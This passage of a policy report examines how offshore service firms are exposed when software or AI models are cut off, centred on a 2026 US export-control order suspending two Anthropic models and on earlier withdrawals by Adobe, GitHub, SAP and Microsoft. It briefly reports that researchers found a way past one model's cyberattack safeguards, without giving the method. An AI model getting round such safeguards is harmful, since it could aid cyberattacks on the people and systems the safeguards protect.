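| Sanctions | A government | US limits on cloud services for Russia | None to several months |
| Rules on countries and ownership | The model provider | OpenAI and China, 2024; Anthropic and Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | About two weeks in 2024, none in 2025 |
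| Staged release | The model provider, sometimes at a government's request | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 | None before the launch |
| Dispute or price change | The model provider | Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | A few days in a dispute, usually weeks for a price |
| Technical failure | Nobody | OpenAI, December 2024 | None |
| Ban by the user's own government | That government | Anthropic and US defence contractors, 2026 | Little or none |

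An export control can work fastest because the government only has to write to one company. Sanctions name a country, company or person and make dealing with them illegal. They often allow some months to wind down existing contracts, but a newly listed company can lose its suppliers the same day. American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so they could also cover a model that runs remotely. None of the six offshore economies is under general American sanctions, although some occupied regions of Ukraine are. The more likely danger is that a government sanctions a single offshore firm, its owner or its client.

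Model providers also decide which countries to serve. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. In September 2025 Anthropic barred, with immediate effect, companies more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China. Under that rule, a call centre in Manila with a Chinese parent would lose Claude even though Anthropic serves the Philippines.

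In a staged release, the provider gives a new model to selected customers first. Nobody loses a model they already use, but an offshore firm outside that group may have to compete for weeks against rivals, or a client's own staff, who have a better one.

Commercial disputes can hurt firms that have no part in them. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice, and its users had no contract with Anthropic. Providers usually announce price rises a few weeks ahead, but a call centre that has promised its client a fixed price per call can't pass them on until the contract is up for renewal.

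Technical failures come without warning but tend to be short. A faulty update in December 2024 took ChatGPT and OpenAI's API down for about four hours.

A firm's own government can also impose a ban. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court called the government's record supporting these steps "slim". A divided appeals panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ.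 To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The ban applied to American organisations, but it would also have affected a programmer in Bengaluru who used Claude through an American aircraft maker's account.

### The order of 12 June

The June order concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had given a preview only to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small number of these partners and Fable 5 to the public. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

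A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models in advance. The order described the arrangement as voluntary.

Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026. It was already Saturday in India, at 2:51 am, and in Manila, at 5:21 am, near the end of a typical shift working US hours. The department barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's briefing for international businesses, gives the deadline as 90 minutes.

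According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents of the United States and includes companies incorporated elsewhere. The ban was therefore slightly narrower than Business Today's description of it as covering everyone who was not a US citizen. TCS and Infosys count as foreign, and so do their engineers on temporary visas in the United States, so an Indian company could not have got round the order by sending staff to work in an American client's office.

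Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter with twelve groups of questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the evidence behind the order, the conditions for lifting it, and whether other developers should expect the same treatment.

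On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick granted the first exemptions from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. They covered "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). More than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to Bove's Fortune article *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

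This exemption treated employees differently from contractors. If an American bank was on the list, its own foreign staff could use Mythos 5, but a TCS engineer assigned to the bank apparently could not. The bank's global capability centre would have been better placed, though perhaps not fully covered, because its staff often work for a local subsidiary. If later exemptions copy this wording, multinationals will have a reason to prefer their own centres to outside providers.

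Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. It came back first on Anthropic's own services, while customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. Mythos 5 initially returned only to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

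### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company had refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

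Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that officials had weighed the danger of letting the model spread and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for the technical assessment.

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that other public models could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. In its view, a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set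 out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. It found in tests that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could do what the report described, and the security experts made the same point in their open letter. Anthropic says government researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government hasn't published its own assessment, so outsiders can't check whether it had evidence of a greater danger.

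The government has a stronger case on procedure than its critics acknowledge, if it did spend hours asking for a voluntary withdrawal before it sent the letter. But its motives are hard to judge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that, given the developer's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, nobody can easily tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company the administration dislikes. Hegseth publicly welcomed the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

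An offshore firm can do little with this argument, whichever side it takes. The two sides examined the evidence together after customers had already lost access to the models. A provider in Chennai with no connection to cybersecurity had no chance to show that its own use was harmless.

### The terms on which the models returned

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so, does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal, and gives customers no part in the agreement.

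Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter flags harmless requests more often than before during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic's software then sends those requests to Opus 4.8. Programmers therefore got back a slightly more restrictive tool than the one they had lost. Anthropic says it will reduce these false alarms.

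A change Anthropic made to its privacy policy during the suspension could matter more to offshore staff. The amended policy states that Anthropic may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer interprets as an effort to comply with the order. With that data, Anthropic could apply a future ban only to foreign users and leave their American clients connected.

### How remote use became an export

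The US government normally controls exports through a published list. An exporter looks up its product, checks whether it needs a licence for the destination and, if so, applies for one. The list did not cover AI models that people use remotely.

Commerce instead used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence for a particular transaction. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new rule. BIS had previously used these letters, notably to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Kessler, BIS does not need formal approval for them from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no such review. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

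The letter cited two legal grounds, and neither fits the order well.

The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members pointed out that the Act requires public notice and consultation between agencies before the government identifies such a technology. They asked whether Commerce had met these requirements and, if not, what entitled it to skip them.

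The second is a rule against exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the order covered every foreign person in every country, including programmers in Kraków and payroll clerks in Cebu.

Even if one of these grounds covers the models, Commerce also has to show that using a model is an export. A programmer in Pune who asks Claude to correct some code receives only text, not the model's parameters or the source code of the software that runs it. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them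 on its website in late June.

The order also relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. A deemed export also requires a "release" of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology does not amount to a release. It also notes that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

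The first of the two main arguments for the government is that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay replies that if sharing object code isn't a controlled release just because people can work backwards from it, giving access to a model shouldn't be one just because people can distill it.

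The second argument, which Rozenshtein raised, is that a model's answers might contain controlled information. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain restricted goods, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considered this legal basis plausible on its face, but doubted that it could justify a ban on all foreign use unless Anthropic's filters were failing. He was writing on 15 June, a day before the letter became public. The letter controlled the two models themselves and didn't mention particular kinds of answer, which weakens the argument considerably.

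Before June, American export controls on AI had dealt almost entirely with chips. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have extended them to some models' parameters, but the Trump administration dropped it in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the June order as an unprecedented step from controlling transfers of technology to controlling the use of a model.

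This step means that offshore service firms now have to think about export controls. A call centre in Manila could ignore the earlier rules because it never imports American chips or source code. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the model stays in the United States and only access to a capability crosses the border. Offshore providers buy that access. If remote use counts as an export, the same reasoning could extend to other American cloud software, starting with tools that find security flaws.

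### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company and Anthropic customer, sued over the order on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it. Legion argues that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from government control.

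There is no sign of a ruling so far. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so it can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that the department has expressly kept the right to bring the restriction back. If the court accepts the government's argument, the main legal question will remain unresolved until the next cutoff.

Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items, issue licences for it and punish violations. The House approved the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The sponsors were mainly concerned about foreign adversaries' use of American cloud services.

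The bill was still in the Senate banking committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it does not appear to have moved since. Its existence helps Legion, because the House would hardly have needed to grant BIS a power it already had.

The bill could help or hurt offshore firms. It would remove the strongest legal objection to cutting off foreign users. But BIS would still have to decide which models count as controlled items, and if it published a list, offshore firms would at least know which models were at risk. At present the department can send a private letter about any model, and an American provider is unlikely to defy it while the courts consider whether it is lawful. Anthropic complied with the June order the same evening, although it thought the order was wrong.

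### What happened to offshore firms

Every offshore user of Fable 5 lost access to it, but three things limited the harm this could do. The model had been on sale for three days, so few firms could have built a client's process around it. Anthropic's older models still worked. In India the letter arrived early on a Saturday, which gave most offices two days to switch to Opus 4.8 before Monday morning.

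Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the firms most likely to notice the suspension were those whose software adopted the newest model automatically. A program usually specifies a model in each request. If an engineer had set a claims-processing system to use Fable 5, or always to use the latest model, its requests would have started to fail on Friday night unless it could switch to another model. Back-office staff would then have found a backlog of unread claims after the weekend.

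Engineers could often fix this by changing one setting, but they first had to find it. The request might come from a sales platform or code-management tool the firm had bought from another company. Greenberg Traurig also advised companies to check whether their promises to customers, data rules and testing procedures allowed the replacement model. An insurer that has approved one model for handling claims may want to test another before its provider uses it, which takes longer than changing the setting.

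The most specific complaint came from Legion, some of whose developers are Canadians in Canada. It alleges that these teams' loss of access significantly affected its business. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but it is relevant here because an American firm with a technical team abroad resembles a small global capability centre. The order cut that team off from a tool its employer was paying for.

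The evidence from India is mostly commentary. The Wire reported that the order came days after news that India had joined a select group of countries with access to the Mythos preview. Aakrit Vaish, founder of the Indian AI venture platform Activate, told TechCrunch that the cutoff "completely changes things" and should alter how Indians think about building their own AI. His remark is about future risk and doesn't describe any interruption to work. The Wire also cites India's large share of Claude use, but that figure predates Fable 5 and covers all of Anthropic's models, most of which stayed available.

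In June, analysts told Business Today that the order was unlikely to disrupt current projects. That was also an opinion, though a plausible one given the short life of Fable 5. Company results can't show whether they were right, because the cutoff fell in the last 18 days of the June quarter, when the large Indian IT companies were barely growing for other reasons, and the models returned on the first day of the next quarter.

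European politicians also reacted sharply. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals piloting it. If he is right, some pilot projects stopped, but he did not describe the consequences. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". As Bracy notes, the European Commission had already proposed measures that month to reduce dependence on foreign technology, so the order added to an existing campaign.

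The order exposed a gap in contracts even where it interrupted little work. Software agreements typically give credits for outages of hours or days and let customers leave after a very long one. An 18-day suspension by government order fell between the two, according to Spencer Fane. Offshore providers are particularly exposed because they may owe their clients a penalty for slow service while having no claim against the company that supplied the model.

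### Which models will the government examine next?

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still unavailable. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government cleared a general release on 8 July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI's other customers had a short wait of about 12 days and could keep using its older models. During that time, though, the government had a say in which companies could use the new one.

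The executive order of 2 June told national security agencies to design a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. A developer can ask whether its unreleased model is capable enough to be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and help choose trusted partners for early use. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

Reddy (2026), in the Indian policy newsletter *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, doubts that the scheme will stay voluntary. Because the test is secret, a developer must take part to learn whether its model is covered. Developers also gain an advantage if their customers are among the trusted partners. Reddy thinks a company is unlikely to decline after what happened to Anthropic. Kessler gave the same impression when he told Congress that companies now know BIS can restrict their models if they stay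 outside the scheme.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. That seems a fair description of how the government handled GPT-5.6, but two interventions in a month do not show that every new model will need government approval.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what was still unknown in mid-October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details. An offshore provider cannot tell from any public document whether its staff will get the next model it plans to use on the launch date, a month later, or only after American firms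 have had it for some time.

### China's draft controls

Chinese models are the main alternative to American ones, and many of the best are open-weight. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already published in open-source releases or research papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

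The Chinese draft and the American order of June therefore restrict nearly opposite things. The American order stopped foreigners from sending requests to a model in an American data centre. Under the Chinese draft, a programmer in Manila could still send requests to a model in China, and a provider in Pune could keep running a Chinese open-weight model it had already downloaded. But if the provider wanted to install a new Chinese model that used a listed technology and had not been made public, the model's developer would need a licence.

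These rules are not final, and until the ministry publishes its final list, exporters of the technologies in the draft must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. The open-source exemption protects models that are already public, so an offshore firm can rely on the versions it has, but later versions may be harder to get.

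## What happened when software services were withdrawn before?

Since 2019, suppliers have withdrawn software from several countries and from individual companies, mostly because of sanctions. Services that ran on the supplier's own computers stopped within days or weeks. Programs on customers' machines kept working, sometimes for years, but without updates or support. Customers who got a service back did so because they went to court or because the supplier obtained a government licence.

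| Cutoff | Legal trigger | Warning | What stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe in Venezuela, 2019 | US order against the Venezuelan government | Three weeks | Nothing, in the end | None | US licence on the last day |
| GitHub in Iran and Crimea, 2019 | US country sanctions | None | Private code stores and paid accounts | About 17 months in Iran | US licence for Iran; Crimea stayed restricted |
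| SAP in Russia, from 2022 | The company's decision, which went beyond sanctions | Weeks for cloud services, 20 months for support | Cloud services, then support | Permanent so far | Not restored |
| Microsoft in Russia, from 2022 | The company's decision, then an EU ban | About three months before the ban took full effect | New sales, then business cloud services | Permanent so far | Not restored |
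| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | US and UK sanctions | 30 days in law, eight in practice | Email, files and other systems | Permanent | Bankruptcy; a court ordered access to the records |
| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025 | EU sanctions | None | Email, messaging and stored data | Eight days | Restored after Nayara sued |
| SAP and Nayara Energy, 2025 | EU sanctions | None | Support and licence keys | At least seven months | Still in court in March 2026 |

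### Venezuela, Iran and Crimea

In August 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13884 against the government of Venezuela. On 7 October Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, emailed its Venezuelan customers that it would close their accounts in three weeks. Adobe told PetaPixel (2019) that the order prohibited almost all transactions between American companies and people in Venezuela. The passage that Global Voices (2019) quotes is narrower and blocks the property of the Venezuelan government, which does not include private customers such as freelance designers. Yet Transferwise, a money-transfer company, also withdrew, citing the same order.

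Adobe repeatedly changed its position on what the order required. The support notice quoted in *Adobe to Ban Users From Venezuela* (Tsai, 2019) ruled out refunds, but two days after its first email Adobe promised them to customers who had bought directly from the company. On 28 October, the deadline, Adobe announced that it had a US licence to keep serving Venezuela, and the accounts stayed open. Some customers had presumably moved their files and bought other programs by then.

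In July 2019, GitHub gave no warning before blocking private code repositories and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia annexed in 2014. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, wrote that the law did not let GitHub tell users in advance. In a message reproduced in GeekWire's *Microsoft-owned GitHub restricts accounts in countries facing U.S. sanctions* (2019), he also said the company had tried hard to do no more than the law required.

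Public code stayed available, and users could reopen a blocked repository by making it public, but this didn't help anyone writing confidential software for a client. *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*, from Investigating & Archiving the Scholarly Git Experience, reports that GitHub located people partly by their internet address and payment history. GitHub therefore also blocked travellers until they left the region, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *US trade sanctions force GitHub to restrict access*. A programmer from Kyiv visiting relatives in Crimea could have lost access to an American client's code during the visit. GitHub obtained a US licence for Iran in January 2021, but the restrictions on Crimea remained.

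### Russia lost its Western software in stages

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, companies acted before most of the legal restrictions took effect. Oracle, the American database company, suspended its Russian operations on 2 March, and Microsoft stopped new sales two days later. In June Microsoft cut back its Russian business, affecting more than 400 jobs, but said it would honour existing contracts, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft scales down Russia operations which may affect more than 400 employees*.

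SAP, a German company whose systems run accounting, stock and payroll for many large firms, stopped sales in Russia on 2 March and announced on 24 March that it would close its cloud services there. Customers who were not under sanctions could have their data deleted, receive it, or move it to a data centre abroad. Those who moved their data abroad could keep using the services until their subscriptions ran out, despite the public shutdown in Russia. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Germany's software giant SAP keeps its Russian clients*, SAP's executive board had written to Russian customers the day before the announcement to recommend that option.

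Luka Mucic, SAP's finance chief, said in InformationWeek's *SAP Exits Russia, Shuts Down Cloud* that SAP could not remotely switch off the programs on its customers' own servers and could at most end support for them. He compared the programs to a car bought the day before the invasion, which would run until it needed a part that nobody would sell. Support lasted longer than his remarks suggested, because SAP let the maintenance contracts run to the end of 2023.

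Governments turned these decisions into law much later. The European Union banned the sale of business-management and design software to the Russian government and Russian companies from 18 December 2023, according to the European Commission's *Software* (2024). The ban covers updates as well as new programs, and suppliers had until 20 March 2024 to end existing contracts. Around that deadline, Microsoft's Russian distributor Softline told business customers that they would lose the Microsoft cloud products they had kept for two years after sales stopped.

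The United States followed with a ban on IT consultancy, and on support and cloud services for the same two categories of software. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, published the ban on 12 June 2024, and it took effect three months later, according to the office's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* (2024). The ban exempts Russian businesses that Americans own or control. The EU similarly lets a supplier serve a multinational with a Russian affiliate, unless the affiliate will be the main user.

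The EU has since extended its bans from software to AI. In July 2025 it added banking software but allowed existing contracts to run until 30 September, according to White & Case's *EU adopts 18th sanctions package against Russia* (2025). In October it banned AI services, which Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) describes as access to models and to platforms for training, adapting and running them. Guidance in January 2026 confirmed that this includes language models reached through an API, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update* (2026). The EU therefore already had its own ban on access to remote models, though one aimed at Russia, an adversary, when the European Commission said of the June 2026 withdrawal that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026).

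A Romanian or Polish software company has to obey that ban as a supplier. It can no longer sell Russian customers a service that contains a language model, even if the model comes from elsewhere.

### A bank and a refinery on sanctions lists

Amsterdam Trade Bank and Nayara Energy, which governments put on sanctions lists by name, had much less time than Russia's software customers.

Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank owned by the large private Russian bank Alfa Bank, had 93 employees in the Netherlands and about 23,000 savers. Britain sanctioned Alfa Bank on 24 March 2022, and the United States sanctioned both banks on 6 April. Each government allowed 30 days to wind down business, but Microsoft shut off the Dutch bank's systems, including its email, eight days after the American sanctions.

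Amsterdam Trade Bank went bankrupt on 22 April, after a last attempt to sell it failed the evening before. GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt* reports that people had described it as a healthy business. The Dutch central bank's letter to the finance minister, *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022), describes parts of its operations as having almost come to a standstill. American software companies had announced that they would end essential licences on 6 May, and the bank could find no other supplier able and willing to step in quickly.

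Microsoft's decision probably hastened the bankruptcy more than it caused it. Other banks had stopped processing payments, the company that connected the bank to Europe's payment system had withdrawn, and British employees had to resign once a UK licence expired. Savers had also been withdrawing money since the invasion. If it had kept its email, the bank might have lasted another fortnight, which could have mattered to a buyer.

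The court-appointed trustees then found that they couldn't read the bank's records. Amazon, which stored some of them, agreed to release 44 terabytes of data to a foundation that the trustees had set up, according to Computable, a Dutch technology publication. Microsoft refused and told the trustees to ask the American authorities for an exemption, which their lawyer expected to take at least six months. On 3 May an Amsterdam judge ordered Microsoft to open the records within 48 hours or pay €10 million a day, up to €100 million. The Dutch deposit guarantee nevertheless paid savers 95 per cent of the protected money within a month, according to De Nederlandsche Bank's *Payout Dutch Deposit Guarantee Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022* (2024).

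The second case took place in India, where Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in Gujarat that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara. The EU put Nayara on its sanctions list in July 2025 with no wind-down period, as Reed Smith's *EU-nough Russian oil* (2025) notes. Microsoft cut off its services on 22 July, and employees lost access to their Outlook email, Teams messaging and stored company data.

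Nayara moved its staff to Rediff, an Indian email provider, which let them email each other again but could not recover the old messages on Microsoft's cloud, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. The company also sued in the Delhi High Court, which called on Microsoft to respond on 28 July. Two days later, Nayara's lawyer told the judge that the service was back. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying it was still talking to the EU about continuity.

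SAP's Indian subsidiary, by contrast, stopped giving Nayara expert support from 24 July, along with the keys needed to install the software on new hardware or to modify it, according to a Delhi High Court (2025) order. The refinery's installed system kept running, but Nayara could not move it to a new server without SAP's help. The judge declined to order immediate relief before hearing from SAP (Jha, *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*).

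Nayara argues that EU sanctions don't bind SAP India, the company it signed with. SAP India replies that it cannot provide the service without its German parent, according to Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*. Most global software works this way, whoever wins the case. A contract with a local subsidiary gives an offshore provider someone to sue, but the subsidiary may be unable to provide the service alone.

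The refinery did have to cut production, but mainly because shipowners wanted to end their contracts and it ran short of storage. By late September it had begun to recover with government help and workarounds, according to Bloomberg's *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back* (2025). An offshore provider would have suffered more from eight days without email, because it has no physical product to keep making and its clients could move the work elsewhere by the end of the week.

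### Why suppliers cut off more customers than they have to

Over-compliance occurs when a supplier refuses to serve customers it could legally serve. Suppliers do this because they gain little from serving a doubtful customer but bear all the risk. Under most American sanctions, a company can owe a civil penalty even if it broke the rules by mistake. In 2025 the maximum penalty for each violation was about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher.

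Suppose a software company earns $300 a year from a small customer whose ownership is unclear. A lawyer would charge $1,500 to check the ownership. Without a check, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum penalty carries an expected cost of $378. The company loses money on the customer either way, so it closes the account. If the customer brought in $200,000 a year, the check would be worth paying for. Small providers in Cebu or Lviv are therefore more likely than TCS to lose a service they were entitled to keep.

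The dispute over the Amsterdam bank shows that suppliers of any size have an incentive to withdraw early. American law required Microsoft to stop serving the bank eventually, but the trustees said the company had a month from 6 April and used only about a week. Microsoft answered that nobody could force it to run criminal and financial risks. *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies* (Wessels, 2023) reports that the judge thought it implausible that giving access to the records would create any serious risk, and described Microsoft as a powerful company avoiding even the smallest danger in its own interest.

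*Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, a briefing by the Dutch law firm VBK, suggests that Microsoft may have deliberately waited for a judgment so that it could defend itself to the sanctions authorities later. This is speculation, but it is consistent with Microsoft's incentives, since refusing at a cost of €10 million a day had become riskier than complying.

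Nayara is a clearer case of over-compliance. The EU listing froze the refiner's assets and barred Europeans from making money or economic resources available to it, but it is debatable whether an email account counts as an economic resource. Microsoft is American and Nayara is Indian. Microsoft also restored the service while Nayara was still on the EU's list, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought the law clearly forbade it. Its initial caution had some basis, though, because its EU subsidiaries must follow EU sanctions.

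GitHub's record is harder to judge. It left public code open and later won a licence for Iran, which supports Friedman's claim that it was trying to restrict little more than the law required. But its method of finding Iranians and Crimeans was bound to catch other people too. Automated location checks make errors, and customers who are wrongly blocked have to prove who they are after losing access.

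### How Russian companies kept working

Most Russian companies went on using the software they already had. The EU and American bans on updates and support in late 2023 and 2024 are evidence of this, since they would have had little purpose if Russian companies had already abandoned the programs. The European Commission said the aim was to deprive Russian companies of the latest developments, so it evidently did not expect factories to stop.

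Old software versions become harder to use each year. In January 2026, for example, Russia raised its standard value-added tax rate from 20 to 22 per cent. A company with a supported accounting system would receive an update with the new rate, the new forms and the rules for invoices that straddle the change. A company on an unsupported SAP system has to program these changes itself or pay a Russian contractor to do it. It also still has security flaws that SAP has fixed for supported customers.

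Piracy filled some of the gaps. In March 2022 the Russian government considered lifting the penalties for using unlicensed software from countries that had imposed sanctions, and illegal copies of Windows, Office and design programs are easy to find. But users can't copy a cloud service, because it doesn't run on their own computers. This is one reason why Russian customers lost cloud services first.

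Russian software replaced Western products unevenly. 1C dominated accounting for small and medium-sized businesses before the war and could take on larger customers. Yandex and VK offered email and office tools. Engineering software was much harder to replace, because Russian design programs handle drawings and ordinary parts but are weaker on complex products such as aircraft engines. Factories also have years of files in the old program's format, and converting them may lose information.

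Russia's replacement of foreign software has also fallen behind schedule. In March 2022, President Putin signed a decree barring state bodies from using foreign software in important infrastructure from 1 January 2025. Officials have since spoken of 2028 for much of the work. Replacing a large company's central business system commonly takes one to three years, during which the company pays for both systems and for the people who move the data. The Russian government could order the replacement because it controls many of the largest buyers. An offshore provider that works inside its clients' systems can't choose a different accounting program for them.

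### The service companies had to move as well

The war also slowed the growth of Ukraine's computer services exports before it reduced them. Exports had grown by close to 40 per cent in 2021. In 2022, the first year of the full-scale invasion, they rose from about $6.9 billion to $7.3 billion, according to the country's national bank. Most of the later decline came in 2023, when they fell to roughly $6.7 billion.

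Programmers could keep working because their work requires little more than a laptop, electricity and an internet connection. Companies moved staff from Kharkiv and Kyiv to western cities in the first weeks, and later bought generators and satellite terminals to get through power cuts. The Lviv IT Cluster, an industry association, estimated that about 57,000 of Ukraine's 285,000 technology specialists were working abroad in 2022. Ukraine barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving, which limited how many more could follow.

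EPAM, an American company that develops software for clients, had more than 58,000 employees at the start of the war in Ukraine, over half of them in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. On 28 February 2022 it withdrew its financial forecast, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day. It stopped working for Russian customers, moved staff, hired in other countries and sold its remaining Russian business in 2023. Revenue still rose 28 per cent in 2022, to $4.8 billion, then fell by nearly 3 per cent in 2023. Strong demand and acquisitions account for part of the 2022 growth, but EPAM could not have grown if it had lost the ability to deliver.

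Some multinationals with their own centres in Russia also moved staff or work abroad. Deutsche Bank employed around 1,500 technology staff in Moscow and St Petersburg and moved several hundred of them to Berlin. Infosys had fewer than 100 people in Russia and moved their work out of the country. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left and not returned, though four in five of them still worked for Russian companies.

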